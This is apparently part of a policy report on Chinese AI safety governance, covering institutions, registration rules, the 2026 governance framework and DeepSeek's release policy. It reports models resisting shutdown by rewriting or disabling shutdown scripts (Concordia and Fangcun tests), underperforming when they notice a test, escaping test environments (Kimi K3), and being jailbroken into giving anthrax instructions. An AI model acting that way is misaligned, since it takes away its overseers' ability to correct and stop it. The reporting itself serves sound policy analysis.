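The association then held a closed workshop on testing frontier models during the July 2026 World AI Conference. I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) reports that more than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, India and the Netherlands. Yao named misuse, loss of control over long periods, and "cognitive erosion" as dangers. He said open methods, shared standards and reproducible tests were the way to build trust. The technical work presented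 came from Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the organizers reported no model tests by the association itself.

The same division of labor holds elsewhere. ChinAI reported that CAICT, under its own name, invited companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments.

Triolo thinks China is building a distributed system, in which Shanghai develops the technical means to test models and researchers in Beijing work out which risks matter and what the standards should be. Foreigners who keep asking where China's safety institute is may therefore be asking the wrong question. Alvin Graylin, who attended the same conference, came away less impressed. His contacts told him that Chinese AI companies mostly treat safety as a matter of complying with regulations, that regulators still focus on controlling information, and that loss of control is largely absent from the companies' priorities,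 though some safety institutions pay it more attention. Both accounts can be right, because the association consists of those institutions and includes none of the companies.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

At the July 2025 conference where the association held its session, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organization with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. Two months later, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the new body would replace the association as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance.

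For a while there was little sign of the association. The head of the Chinese delegation did not mention it at the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). China also sent fewer people and made fewer announcements than it had at the Paris summit, perhaps because the New Delhi summit fell during the Chinese New Year.

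On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kenya, but no major Western democracy. No country had announced beforehand that it would join, which AI Central's *China Plants The Flag* (2026) took as a sign of long preparation behind the scenes. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and the UN secretary-general attended. The next day, Xi Jinping addressed the conference in person for the first time. He promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

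The Geopolitechs prediction has held up well as a forecast about prestige. Professors launched the association at a side event, whereas WAICO had a founding agreement, the foreign minister's signature and the president's support. The contrast suggests that Beijing can build an international institution within a year when the purpose matters enough to it. According to Graylin, WAICO's main purpose is to provide poorer countries with AI infrastructure and skills. Analysts quoted in Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* also saw it as a coalition built around access to AI.

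However, WAICO has not taken over the association's work. Two days after the signing, the association hosted its workshop for delegates from Britain and the United States, neither of which had joined WAICO. Chinese experts who want to discuss dangerous capabilities with the countries that have the leading laboratories still need a forum outside WAICO. That could change if WAICO starts setting standards for safety tests, so Graylin advises watching its first work program.

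### What it cost and what would make it a stronger signal

The association required little of the Chinese state. The members already existed, their scientists already attended international meetings, and no new law followed. In Quek's terms, very little of this is a sunk cost. Creating the association did take some political effort, since someone had to reconcile rival institutes that each wanted the role. Officials also gave a public platform to people who warn of extinction, and those people can now quote the association's founding text when they argue for stricter rules. But these burdens were small because nearly every important institute got a place, and a government interested only in prestige would probably have accepted them too.

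The association's workshops are closed, and outsiders can't see what its experts tell officials, but its members' published research is much easier to examine. For example, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 tests of 18 models used Inspect, the British institute's testing software, which foreign researchers already know.

The association has been active regularly since its launch but has done little. Its founders may have wanted a seat in the institutes' network, but when the network met in Vancouver in mid-2025, Australia's Department of Industry (2025) listed representatives from nine jurisdictions, and China was not one of them. The association kept holding meetings, which might suggest that its members wanted more than a seat, although continuing required little of them.

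Several changes would say more about Beijing's intentions:

| Change | What a government without real concern would dislike about it | How outsiders would know |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff and budget | Very little, since the sums are small | Official budgets and job advertisements |
| Published tests that name Chinese models | Bad results could embarrass leading companies and cost them customers | They could read the reports and repeat the tests |
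| Tests before release, with power to delay | Companies would lose time to foreign rivals | A published rule, or a delayed launch |
| Joint tests with a foreign institute | Foreign officials would learn where Chinese models are weak | The partner would publish its own account |

Staff would matter mostly because the other changes require them. The power to delay a release would be the hardest to fake, because it would slow down companies that the government wants to succeed. Named results would also clearly break with current practice, because CAICT publishes most of its findings anonymously.

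Joint testing may be the most achievable step. Singapore has already worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on attacking models to find their weaknesses, and Britain's institute has approached Chinese organizations. Graylin's contacts in Shanghai volunteered support for international safety-testing standards modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's. Testing with the American institute would be harder, partly because the United States put the Beijing Academy on its Entity List in March 2025, which bars American organizations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. The listing does not forbid scientific contact, but it makes American partners cautious. The lack of joint tests with them is therefore poor evidence of what Beijing would accept.

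## Party documents and binding rules

Unlike the association, the party-state can stop a Chinese company from releasing a model. Since 2023 it has required companies to get approval before they offer a chatbot to the public, and its leaders have spoken more and more openly about AI escaping human control. Companies must spend money and time to comply with the rules, whereas leaders give up almost nothing by issuing warnings. An outsider needs to know whether the rules and the warnings concern the same danger.

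### What the leaders have said

In July 2024 the party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, which sets domestic priorities about once every five years. In its resolution the Committee called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI". Concordia AI noted that the official English version used "safety", while translations of some earlier documents used "security". The Committee grouped AI with cybersecurity, biosecurity and natural disasters as a matter of national and public security. In a study guide issued with the resolution, the party told members not to sacrifice safety for development.

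Individual leaders have described the danger more vividly. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, Premier Li Qiang called human control over AI a red line. A year later Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's seven-member top body, told the same forum that unchecked international competition in AI was a "gray rhino". Chinese officials use the term for a likely but neglected danger. He compared safety measures to a car's brakes, without which a driver cannot accelerate with confidence. Concordia AI pointed out that senior officials rarely apply the term to a specific risk, and that its use in finance had tended to come with concrete government action.

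Ding's warning also suited China's interests. A country with fewer advanced chips than its main rival gains if everyone competes less, whether or not its leaders fear a catastrophe. In the same speech, Ding argued that AI should not become a "game for the rich".

At the Shanghai conference of July 2026, Xi Jinping said that the authorities should pay close attention to the risks arising from AI and that it should "always remain under human control", according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Government advisers under Xue Lan had written much the same into their ethical norms in 2021, but the phrase carries more authority coming from Xi.

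Some state advisers think the danger is less pressing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledged the risk of losing control of human-level AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term.

### Why the resolution weighs more than a speech

Officials are more accountable for a plenum resolution than for a speech at Davos. The Central Committee adopts the text as a body, ministries draw up plans to carry it out, and officials cite it when they ask for money, staff or new powers. The resolution containing the AI provision set a 2029 deadline for its reforms. In early 2025, Concordia AI expected that the provision would "certainly be implemented", although it was unclear how.

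In costly-signaling terms, the resolution ties the hands of ministers and provincial officials, whose careers suffer if they ignore it. It ties the leadership's hands much less, because the leaders decide what counts as carrying it out and the wording gives them latitude. Chinese regulators already ran an approval system for chatbots when the Committee met, so an official could argue that a modest extension of it fulfilled the resolution, even if nobody tested whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

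A serious effort to implement the resolution would probably include a law giving an agency power over dangerous models, technical standards specifying what the agency should test for, and emergency plans. Progress on these has been uneven.

In February 2025 the government replaced its 2005 national emergency response plan with one that lists AI safety among the risks officials must monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Three days later Xi discussed AI at a Politburo study session on public security. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, had already published a draft list of 24 existing and planned standards in January 2025. The planned standards included some on loss of control. One of these was a guide to building safeguards against it, though Concordia AI could not tell whether anybody was writing it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports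 that the committee has since formed a working group on AI safety, whose tasks include proposing a structured system of standards.

China has made little progress towards an AI law. In May 2024 the State Council listed one as "under preparation", but in March 2025 the legislature's leaders promised only to strengthen research on the subject. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating that research. The delay does not prove indifference, since a legislative official said in July 2024 that the legislature preferred to apply existing rules flexibly and pass minor legislation where needed. But two years after the plenum, no statute required developers to address catastrophic risk.

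### How a chatbot gets its registration

The strongest evidence that Beijing will make its companies pay for *anquan* is registration. Regulators introduced it in July 2023 for chatbots, image generators and similar services open to the public. Concordia AI, drawing on a Chinese consulting company and other analysts, describes a demanding process that resembles licensing:

1. The company assesses the safety and security of its service, using a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024 as its guide.
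2. As part of that assessment, the company tests the model on a bank of questions covering the risks in the document. Companies must now refresh this kind of bank every month.
3. The company gives the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, access to the model before launch, and officials check its performance themselves.
4. The regulator's provincial office and its national office both have to approve the service before the company can register it.

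The access in the third step is more than British officials could legally demand when they relied on the promises made at Bletchley.

Regulators registered 238 services in 2024, or about 20 a month, bringing the total to 302. The only later figure at hand is weak because it comes from a ChatGPT answer, reproduced in a post on a translator's blog (Cowhig, 2026). It gives 748 services by the end of 2025, plus 435 locally registered applications built on registered models. If that is right, regulators registered nearly twice as many services in 2025 as in 2024. Neither figure shows how many companies regulators turned away or how long the others waited, so the size of the burden remains uncertain.

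China's chatbot rules clearly placed a large burden on its companies at the start. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a longer version of a Reuters story, reports that Chinese companies delayed chatbot launches for months in 2023 while the regulator finished its rules, then released several major products once the rules took effect that August. ChatGPT had been gaining users around the world since November 2022, so the government was holding back an industry that was already behind.

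In Quek's terms, the lost months were a sunk cost, and the monthly upkeep of the question bank is an installment cost, which companies continue to bear. The government also bears some of the cost, since it wants AI to drive economic growth.

### What registration screens for

China's binding AI rules were burdensome, but even a government with no fear of catastrophe would have had good reason to adopt them. Sheehan and Singer, two China specialists at the Carnegie Endowment, judge in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of these rules, with privacy, discrimination and effects on employment as secondary concerns.

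TC260's document fits that judgment. Its tests concentrate on violations of core socialist values, discriminatory content and commercial violations. The document also mentions "long-term risks", including models that deceive people, copy themselves or help with cyber attacks, but these are not the focus of the tests.

Testing for illegal content overlaps somewhat with preventing catastrophic risk. A model that refuses to write illegal content will usually also refuse a plain request for a bomb recipe, and a company that has built filters, a testing team and a channel to the regulator could use them for other dangers. But the question bank measures what a model will write, not what it could do for somebody who got past its refusals, which is what matters for biological weapons and many cyber attacks. Simple jailbreaks extracted instructions for anthrax from DeepSeek's R1 despite its approval.

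Registration also comes too late to address some dangers. It applies when a company offers a service to the Chinese public, so a company can train a powerful model and use it internally without any approval. A rule like China's would not have covered the internal evaluation in which OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Officials also cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, though they can withdraw approval for a chatbot.

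The law could narrow each of these gaps without much difficulty. Compliance Week, a trade publication, argues that regulators could extend the assessment from content to capabilities without any new legal theory. They would need standards defining which models trigger the extra review and what evidence developers must file. Regulators could then require developers to disclose advanced cyber and autonomous abilities, attach access conditions to the registration, and require new checks after retraining. The proposal by Zhang and colleagues to make a safety framework a condition of registration would use the same registration process.

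China already has a licensing system that regulators use every week, so the lack of a test for dangerous capabilities is more informative than it would be in a country that had to build such a system first. Regulators may still have a good reason to wait. Nobody can reliably measure how much a model helps someone trying to make a bioweapon, and a bad test could delay harmless products while missing dangerous ones.

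### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The government discusses catastrophic risk most fully in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has published each September since 2024 under the regulator's guidance. The framework lists risks, suggests technical countermeasures, and gives advice to developers and users.

| Version | On loss of control | On weapons and cyber attacks | Main addition |
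|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power | AI might help malicious actors gain nuclear or biochemical weapons knowledge | A classification of risks |
| 2.0, September 2025 | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; suggests circuit breakers and one-click control | Terrorists might extract weapons knowledge; developers should keep sensitive data out of training | Grading of risks and advice for each stage of a system's life |
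| 3.0, September 2026 | Some models have refused to shut down or hidden their abilities from testers | AI agents may attack computer systems on their own to complete a task | A separate scheme for managing agents |

The first version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* speculated about future machines, while *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) reports on existing ones. It describes models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts to finish a task, models that deliberately did worse on a test after noticing they were being tested, and models that broke out of isolated test environments into real outside systems to improve their scores. It warns that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, and that its progress might outrun people's ability to foresee and control it.

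An expert could find all of this in Western research and news reports, and the drafters attribute it to industry reports. Still, they chose to include it in a document that Chinese officials and companies read, and they concluded that such behavior challenges the validity of safety evaluations. That conclusion is awkward for the state because registration depends on an evaluation before launch. A model that can recognize a test and adjust its answers could pass the regulator's check and behave differently afterward.

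The third version covers catastrophic risk alongside several very different concerns. The drafters list foreign export controls, which can cut China off from chips and software, as an inherent safety risk of AI. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, notes that the document also covers threats to the state's ideological security, cultural diversity and limits on carbon emissions, and that an appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty. The drafters call promoting innovation the "first priority" and promise only to study common principles for dealing with catastrophic risks.

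The framework creates no legal duties. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar in Beijing, told state television in an interview carried by 杭州网 (*新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026) that the document was guidance, but that regulators could use it as a standard for judging companies. He also suggested that companies would comply to earn their customers' trust. The risk grades come closest to linking obligations to what a model can do, because they take into account a system's level of intelligence, along with the kind of use and the number of users. But a grade in a guidance document does not oblige a company to test a more intelligent model more thoroughly, or to delay it.

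Sheehan and Singer expect some of the framework to become rules, and faster than similar guidance would in the United States. TC260 published its list of planned standards four months after the framework's first version, and standards for labeling AI-generated content were in force by the following autumn. Those standards help officials and users trace what AI has produced, a long-standing aim of Chinese internet regulation. Ten days after the second version, the committee invited organizations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks. So far, China has shown that it can quickly turn guidance on content into binding rules, but nothing comparable has emerged on weapons or loss of control.

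The framework is clearly meant partly for foreign readers, since each version appeared in both Chinese and English. But Sheehan and Singer concluded that the second version was mainly a domestic document, because it appeared during a Chinese cybersecurity week instead of at the United Nations a week later, and because the first version had led to Chinese standards. The third version also came out during the cybersecurity week, but a foreign ministry spokesman cited it the next day when reporters asked him about American warnings, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). A document can serve both domestic and diplomatic purposes, and a government that wanted only the diplomatic benefit could have written a much shorter one.

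Officials have also openly acknowledged gaps in testing. Wang Zhiwei, who works for the regulator's data and technology center, told the state broadcaster that routine professional testing of safety guardrails urgently needed improvement, as did testing for poisoned training data and for backdoors in open-source components (央广网, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). Another official involved described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Such a system would answer much of the outside criticism of Chinese safety claims if the third parties were independent and could publish their findings.

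### The rules and standards of 2026

In July 2026 a research center under the industry ministry began building a safety benchmark for generative AI and recruiting companies and experts to help. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists the benchmark's six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The center plans to combine human oversight with automated tests that feed a model many unusual inputs. The plan also covers resistance to jailbreaks, which would reduce some catastrophic misuse, but none of the six dimensions measures dangerous capability. The center intends to cover 31 risks in five categories. The current national standard for generative AI services also lists 31 risks, so the benchmark may be a better way of testing for what regulators already check.

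Measures on AI agents come closer to addressing loss of control. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued joint guidelines for agents. Mint reports that the agencies defined agents as systems capable of perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. Under the guidelines, developers should be able to detect, interrupt, block and reverse an agent's improper behavior, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The agencies named "operational loss of control" as a danger.

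That phrase is ambiguous in much the same way as *anquan*. It appears beside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities, and it could describe either an agent that deletes the wrong files or one that resists its operators. Narrow permissions, a record of its actions and a reliable off switch make an agent less dangerous whatever the cause of its misbehavior. The document's Chinese title includes the word "opinions", a form that ministries use to set policy and that normally carries no penalties of its own, even though press reports describe its contents as requirements.

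In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the controls of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape such environments and attack real systems. She did not name Moonshot in the remarks that Reuters reported, and Reuters mentioned no penalty for the company.

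China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard on the safety of AI agents, which Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said would be the first of its kind in the world. Its importance will depend on what it requires. A requirement to log what agents do would be useful and easy to meet. If the standard required developers to show before release that an agent cannot break out of its test environment, some would need months to comply, and it would be the first Chinese rule to impose such a burden to address a danger on the catastrophic list.

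China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, includes a new article on AI that commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening the monitoring and assessment of risks. The article does not require developers to test for dangerous capabilities or to withhold a model that has them, but it gives regulators a firmer legal basis if they later want to impose such requirements.

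### Costs for *anquan*, not yet for catastrophe

By October 2026, no Chinese rule in force required a company to spend significant money or time specifically on preventing a catastrophe. Companies spend both on registration, but nearly all of it goes to other purposes. SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had published tests for all three main dangers, as one would expect when regulators do not ask for them.

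Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the American official in the worked example began with a 30% estimate that Beijing was serious about catastrophic risk. If he thinks 95% of serious Chinese governments and 90% of unserious ones would run registration in its present form, its existence raises his estimate only to about 31%. If he also thinks 40% of serious governments and 5% of unserious ones would by now have adopted a rule that could delay a dangerous model, the lack of such a rule lowers the original 30% to about 21%. If he lowers the 40% to 20% because he believes a serious government would see little urgency while its companies trail the Americans, the estimate falls only to about 27%.

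That last assumption has become harder to defend as Chinese models have improved and the regulator's experts have begun to describe models that deceive their testers. But the American federal government had no binding rule of this kind either, and few people conclude from that alone that no one in Washington worries about AI.

*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a LessWrong post, argues that Chinese rules at least as strong as SB 53, California's law on frontier AI developers, would make Beijing's appeals for cooperation more credible in Washington, and that speeches by Li Qiang would not. Copying the California law, which requires safety frameworks, would be a fairly modest step, because Chinese regulators already collect far more paperwork before a chatbot can launch. Foreigners could read these frameworks, unlike the tests that companies submit to the regulator for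 registration.

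## DeepSeek's conditions for withholding its strongest models

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek posted a summary of its "systemic risk" policy in the transparency center of its website, including conditions for releasing the weights of its strongest models. No Chinese law required it to say when it would withhold a model. DeepSeek had promised to define risk baselines when it signed the Alliance's 2024 pledge, but had kept such work private until the December post. In September 2025, DIGITIMES relayed a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had quietly evaluated its systems for frontier risks, with no details of the scope or timing. Experts attributed Chinese companies' secrecy to official caution about AI's dangers and fear of eroding market confidence.

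### The four risks and the three levels

According to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), DeepSeek describes its systemic risk policy as an internal framework for identifying, measuring and reducing such risks throughout a model's life. "Systemic risk" is close in meaning to "catastrophic risk". DeepSeek focuses on four: cyber attacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

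The fullest account of the summary is 刘 (2026), *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. DeepSeek worries that AI makes it easier to attack computer systems or develop weapons. It defines manipulation as changing people's behavior or beliefs on a large scale through persuasion or deception, and loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. It adds that the danger also depends on a model's tendencies, the resources it can use and where it runs. For example, it distinguishes a model that can deceive people and is inclined to from one that can but isn't.

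An online service adds guardrails to a model, such as filters on requests and answers, but people who download the weights do not get them. DeepSeek therefore assesses online access and open release separately. 刘 reports that every model DeepSeek plans to release openly must go through tests in all four areas without the service's guardrails. The technology site IT之家 mentions these tests only as a condition at the second level, so weaker models may get a lighter version.

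DeepSeek then compares the new model with reference models in each risk area and assigns it one of three levels. For the upper two levels, it does a red-line analysis, which compares the remaining risk with a limit the company has set.

| Level | The model's ability in the risk area | Online service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Allowed after the applicable safety assessments | Allowed after the applicable safety assessments |
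| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Needs a red-line analysis, strict safeguards and approval | Also needs tests without guardrails and the committee's approval; DeepSeek must consider a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Needs a red-line analysis; no release if the risk is unacceptable | Withheld unless the committee approves and tests show a sufficient safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally |

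The committee in the table is an ethics committee that DeepSeek set up to supervise and carry out the policy. Its members, at least seven including a chair and two vice-chairs, come from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee invites outside experts when it thinks they are necessary.

### The rule applied to three imagined models

Suppose DeepSeek scores models from 0 to 100 on their ability to carry out cyber attacks. The strongest open-weight model from any company scores 60 and the strongest closed model scores 80. These numbers and the three DeepSeek models below are invented.

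Model A scores 50, which puts it at L1. After the applicable safety assessments, DeepSeek can offer it online and publish its weights without a committee vote.

Model B scores 65, which puts it at L2. Before any release, DeepSeek must compare the remaining risk with its red line, add strict safeguards and get explicit approval. To publish the weights, it must also test the model without guardrails, get the committee's approval and consider releasing the model in stages.

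Model C scores 82, which puts it at L3. DeepSeek keeps the weights private unless its tests show a wide enough margin between the remaining risk and the red line. If the risk is unacceptable, it does not release the model.

A model could reach different levels in different areas, say L1 for manipulation and L2 for biology. Since a company can't release the weights for one subject and withhold them for another, the release decision presumably depends on the highest level.

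Now suppose a rival publishes an open-weight model that scores 70. Model B has not changed, but it drops to L1, and the committee no longer has to vote on it. If the closed leaders then reach 90, Model C drops to L2, and DeepSeek no longer has to prove a safety margin before publishing the model's weights. In practice, the boundary between L1 and L2 can only rise, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

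The Seoul commitments, by contrast, asked for thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, regardless of what other companies had released. DeepSeek's red lines could serve as such thresholds at L2 and L3, but neither 刘 nor IT之家 reports a specific red line. At L1, a model that could help someone make a weapon would still have to pass a safety assessment, but comparison with other models on the market would count in its favor.

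The relative test is defensible. If a more capable model is already free to download, an attacker has little reason to choose a weaker one, so a developer that withholds it loses users and protects almost nobody. Several American laboratories have also made their promises to pause depend on what competitors do.

The defense assumes that an attacker chooses a model mainly for its ability to do harm. A weaker model that readily answers dangerous questions might be more useful to him than a stronger one that refuses. The rule also makes every company's restraint depend on the least careful company. If Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba all adopted DeepSeek's levels and one other company did not, that company's releases would keep raising the point at which the others had to slow down.

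### How far DeepSeek is from the third level

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives the most recent estimate of the gap, putting Chinese AI about six to seven months behind American AI. It also estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese laboratories could not benefit from following the Americans, for example by learning from their models and published methods. The third level is therefore harder to reach than the current gap suggests, because much of what keeps Chinese laboratories close would stop helping them once they caught up. If DeepSeek gained a month on the leaders every half-year, it would still need more than three years to catch up.

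An American government evaluation put DeepSeek slightly further back, at eight months behind the US frontier. CAISI, a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology that tests AI models, examined DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that it was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed. These estimates cover general ability, but DeepSeek assigns its levels by risk area, so a model could reach L3 in cyber attacks well before it matched the leading models overall.

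CAISI's evaluation also shows how much the choice of tests matters. DeepSeek's technical report presented V4 as competitive with leading American models on a range of benchmarks. CAISI found that the model did worse on some benchmarks that DeepSeek had not featured, including one for cyber skills. DeepSeek has reason to choose tests that flatter a model when advertising it, but tests that understate its abilities when assigning it a risk level, because a lower score means fewer conditions. If DeepSeek advertised a model as equal to the best American ones while classing it as L1, outsiders could point to the contradiction.

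The best evidence of where DeepSeek's recent models would fall comes from an outside test that DeepSeek paid for. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published a week before the policy, covers the August version of V4 Pro and five areas, which are DeepSeek's four with chemistry and biology counted separately. In all five, the model's dangerous abilities were below those of both the best closed model and the best open-weight models in the comparison. On those results, V4 Pro would have been L1 in every area, and DeepSeek could have published its weights without a committee vote.

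The committee's first real decision will therefore probably concern an L2 model. To reach L2, DeepSeek only has to match the best open model in one area, and that model may well come from another Chinese company a few months ahead of it.

### Concordia AI's tests

Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy whose newsletter follows AI safety in China, has DeepSeek as a client. Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI* reports that Concordia has formal cooperation agreements with DeepSeek, MiniMax and Huawei. In September 2026, Concordia worked with Zhipu on a risk-management framework for open-weight models. As an evaluator with many clients in the industry, Concordia has some reason not to embarrass them.

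The terms of the assessment reduced that problem. Concordia AI reports that it designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, and that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. It also reports that the two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. However, Concordia used only DeepSeek's programming interface, as any customer could, so it did not inspect the model's internal workings.

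The August version was much safer than its April predecessor, but deliberate attempts to get round its safeguards still weakened them considerably. In shutdown tests, the model rewrote the shutdown script to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without DeepSeek's guardrails, which supports DeepSeek's decision to assess the two routes separately. It also exposes the weakness of the L1 rule, because DeepSeek assigns its levels mainly by capability, and Concordia AI warns that lower dangerous capabilities do not necessarily mean lower risk once a model is in use.

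A second Beijing group, Fangcun AI, found something similar without funding, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, a Reuters story in the Straits Times, reports that the group ran 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash, a newer DeepSeek model, in October. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The figure fell to 2% when the researchers explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown.

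The two groups tested different models in different ways, so the 39% and 40% figures are probably close by coincidence. Each group also found signs that its model recognized it was being tested, so the models may behave differently in ordinary use. But a paid evaluator and an unpaid one both reported that DeepSeek's models sometimes resist being switched off, so there is less reason to suspect that Concordia softened its findings.

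Commissioning the assessment was a stronger signal than publishing the policy. DeepSeek paid for the assessment, gave up control over the result, and let findings be published that a competitor could quote. An unserious company would have been more likely to keep the right to suppress them. But the assessment probably cost little, and DeepSeek had some idea of what to expect from its own tests.

### What withholding a model would cost

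Open release is central to how DeepSeek presents itself. DeepSeek describes itself as a research team "adhering to an open-source approach" in a public explanation of its training methods, and Clubic's *Craintes sur l'IA* notes that it had so far released almost all its large models openly. DeepSeek reaffirmed that approach in the policy summary, arguing that open weights help research, the economy and society's defenses.

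Openness has also brought DeepSeek users around the world. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls Chinese open-weight models "unavoidable" in global competition. Companies can run them on their own machines and adapt them. In the week after its release in October 2026, V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models. It processed about 33.6 trillion tokens, the units of text that models read and write, that week. If DeepSeek withheld its next model, many of these users could switch to an open model from Moonshot, Zhipu or Alibaba, and some would stay there.

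DeepSeek could withhold a model's weights and still sell access through its own service, where no other host could undercut it with the same weights. American laboratories make most of their money this way. A company that no longer found open release profitable could therefore present a commercial decision as a safety measure. DeepSeek would give stronger evidence of concern about safety if it also limited what the hosted model could do or delayed the service, since either would reduce its revenue.

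DeepSeek has so far sacrificed little under the policy and has yet to withhold anything. The company also judges itself at every step. It chooses the reference models and the tests, its own staff sit on the committee, and it keeps the proof of a safety margin at L3 in an internal record. It has published only a summary. 刘 doubts whether companies will strictly enforce their own promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

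Publishing the levels did give outsiders something to check. Any well-equipped laboratory can compare a new DeepSeek model with the best open one and tell roughly whether the new model belongs at L2. If DeepSeek releases an L2 model, reporters can ask whether the committee approved it and why. They had no rule to ask about before December, though the company could still refuse to answer.

### Other reasons to publish the policy

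DeepSeek's vocabulary matches that of the European Commission (2025), which uses "systemic risks" for the risks from the most advanced models. Developers can follow the safety chapter of the Commission's code of practice to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Every signatory must assess four risks: cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's list is the same except that it leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. The code also calls for signatories to publish a summary of their safety framework where necessary, and DeepSeek published a summary.

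If DeepSeek wrote the policy to keep its access to European customers, the policy is weaker evidence of the company's own fears. The resemblance may have a simpler explanation, because DeepSeek notes that people also call these dangers "frontier risks", and Concordia had used almost the same categories a week earlier. But Concordia also has a link to Europe, since the European AI Office chose it as one of 20 organizations for a workshop on who should be qualified to test advanced models. A wish to keep European customers explains the policy's terms and summary better than its special conditions on open weights.

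DeepSeek also had domestic reasons for setting these conditions. In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on some AI technology. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column, concluded that the government was making clear that it could shut off the flow of open models, but was not doing so. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, adds that officials had recently announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI. A company that already reviews its own releases can tell regulators that a ban is unnecessary, and it may also influence the rules they write.

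These motives make the policy weaker evidence of DeepSeek's sincerity, but they could make the company more likely to follow it. Once officials or European regulators rely on the policy, DeepSeek risks more than embarrassment by ignoring it.

### What Tencent, Alibaba and Moonshot have disclosed

DeepSeek's policy followed a run of disclosures by other Chinese companies. SemiAnalysis had earlier found a sparse record, but Thorbecke, who writes on Asian technology for Bloomberg, saw the disclosures as a sign that companies were getting more serious.

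In November 2026 Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model that included independent evaluations of frontier risks. According to Thorbecke, no major Chinese AI company had done this before. Báo Mới reports that the evaluators, Fangcun AI and Alice, a start-up with Israeli and American roots, assessed Hy4 before Tencent released its weights. By using outside testers before release, Tencent risked unfavorable findings while it could still change the model. By contrast, DeepSeek's August model was already in use when Concordia published its assessment.

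Alibaba added new guardrails to its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed. None of these companies has come closer to doing what DeepSeek only promises to do. But this is weak evidence that Alibaba is concerned about catastrophe, because it can charge for access to the closed version, so it had a reason to keep that version closed anyway.

On 24 October, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and announced that it had removed cyber-related material from the data and trial-and-error environments used to train the model. It kept the model's general coding skills and planned to release the weights by 4 November. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to release open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

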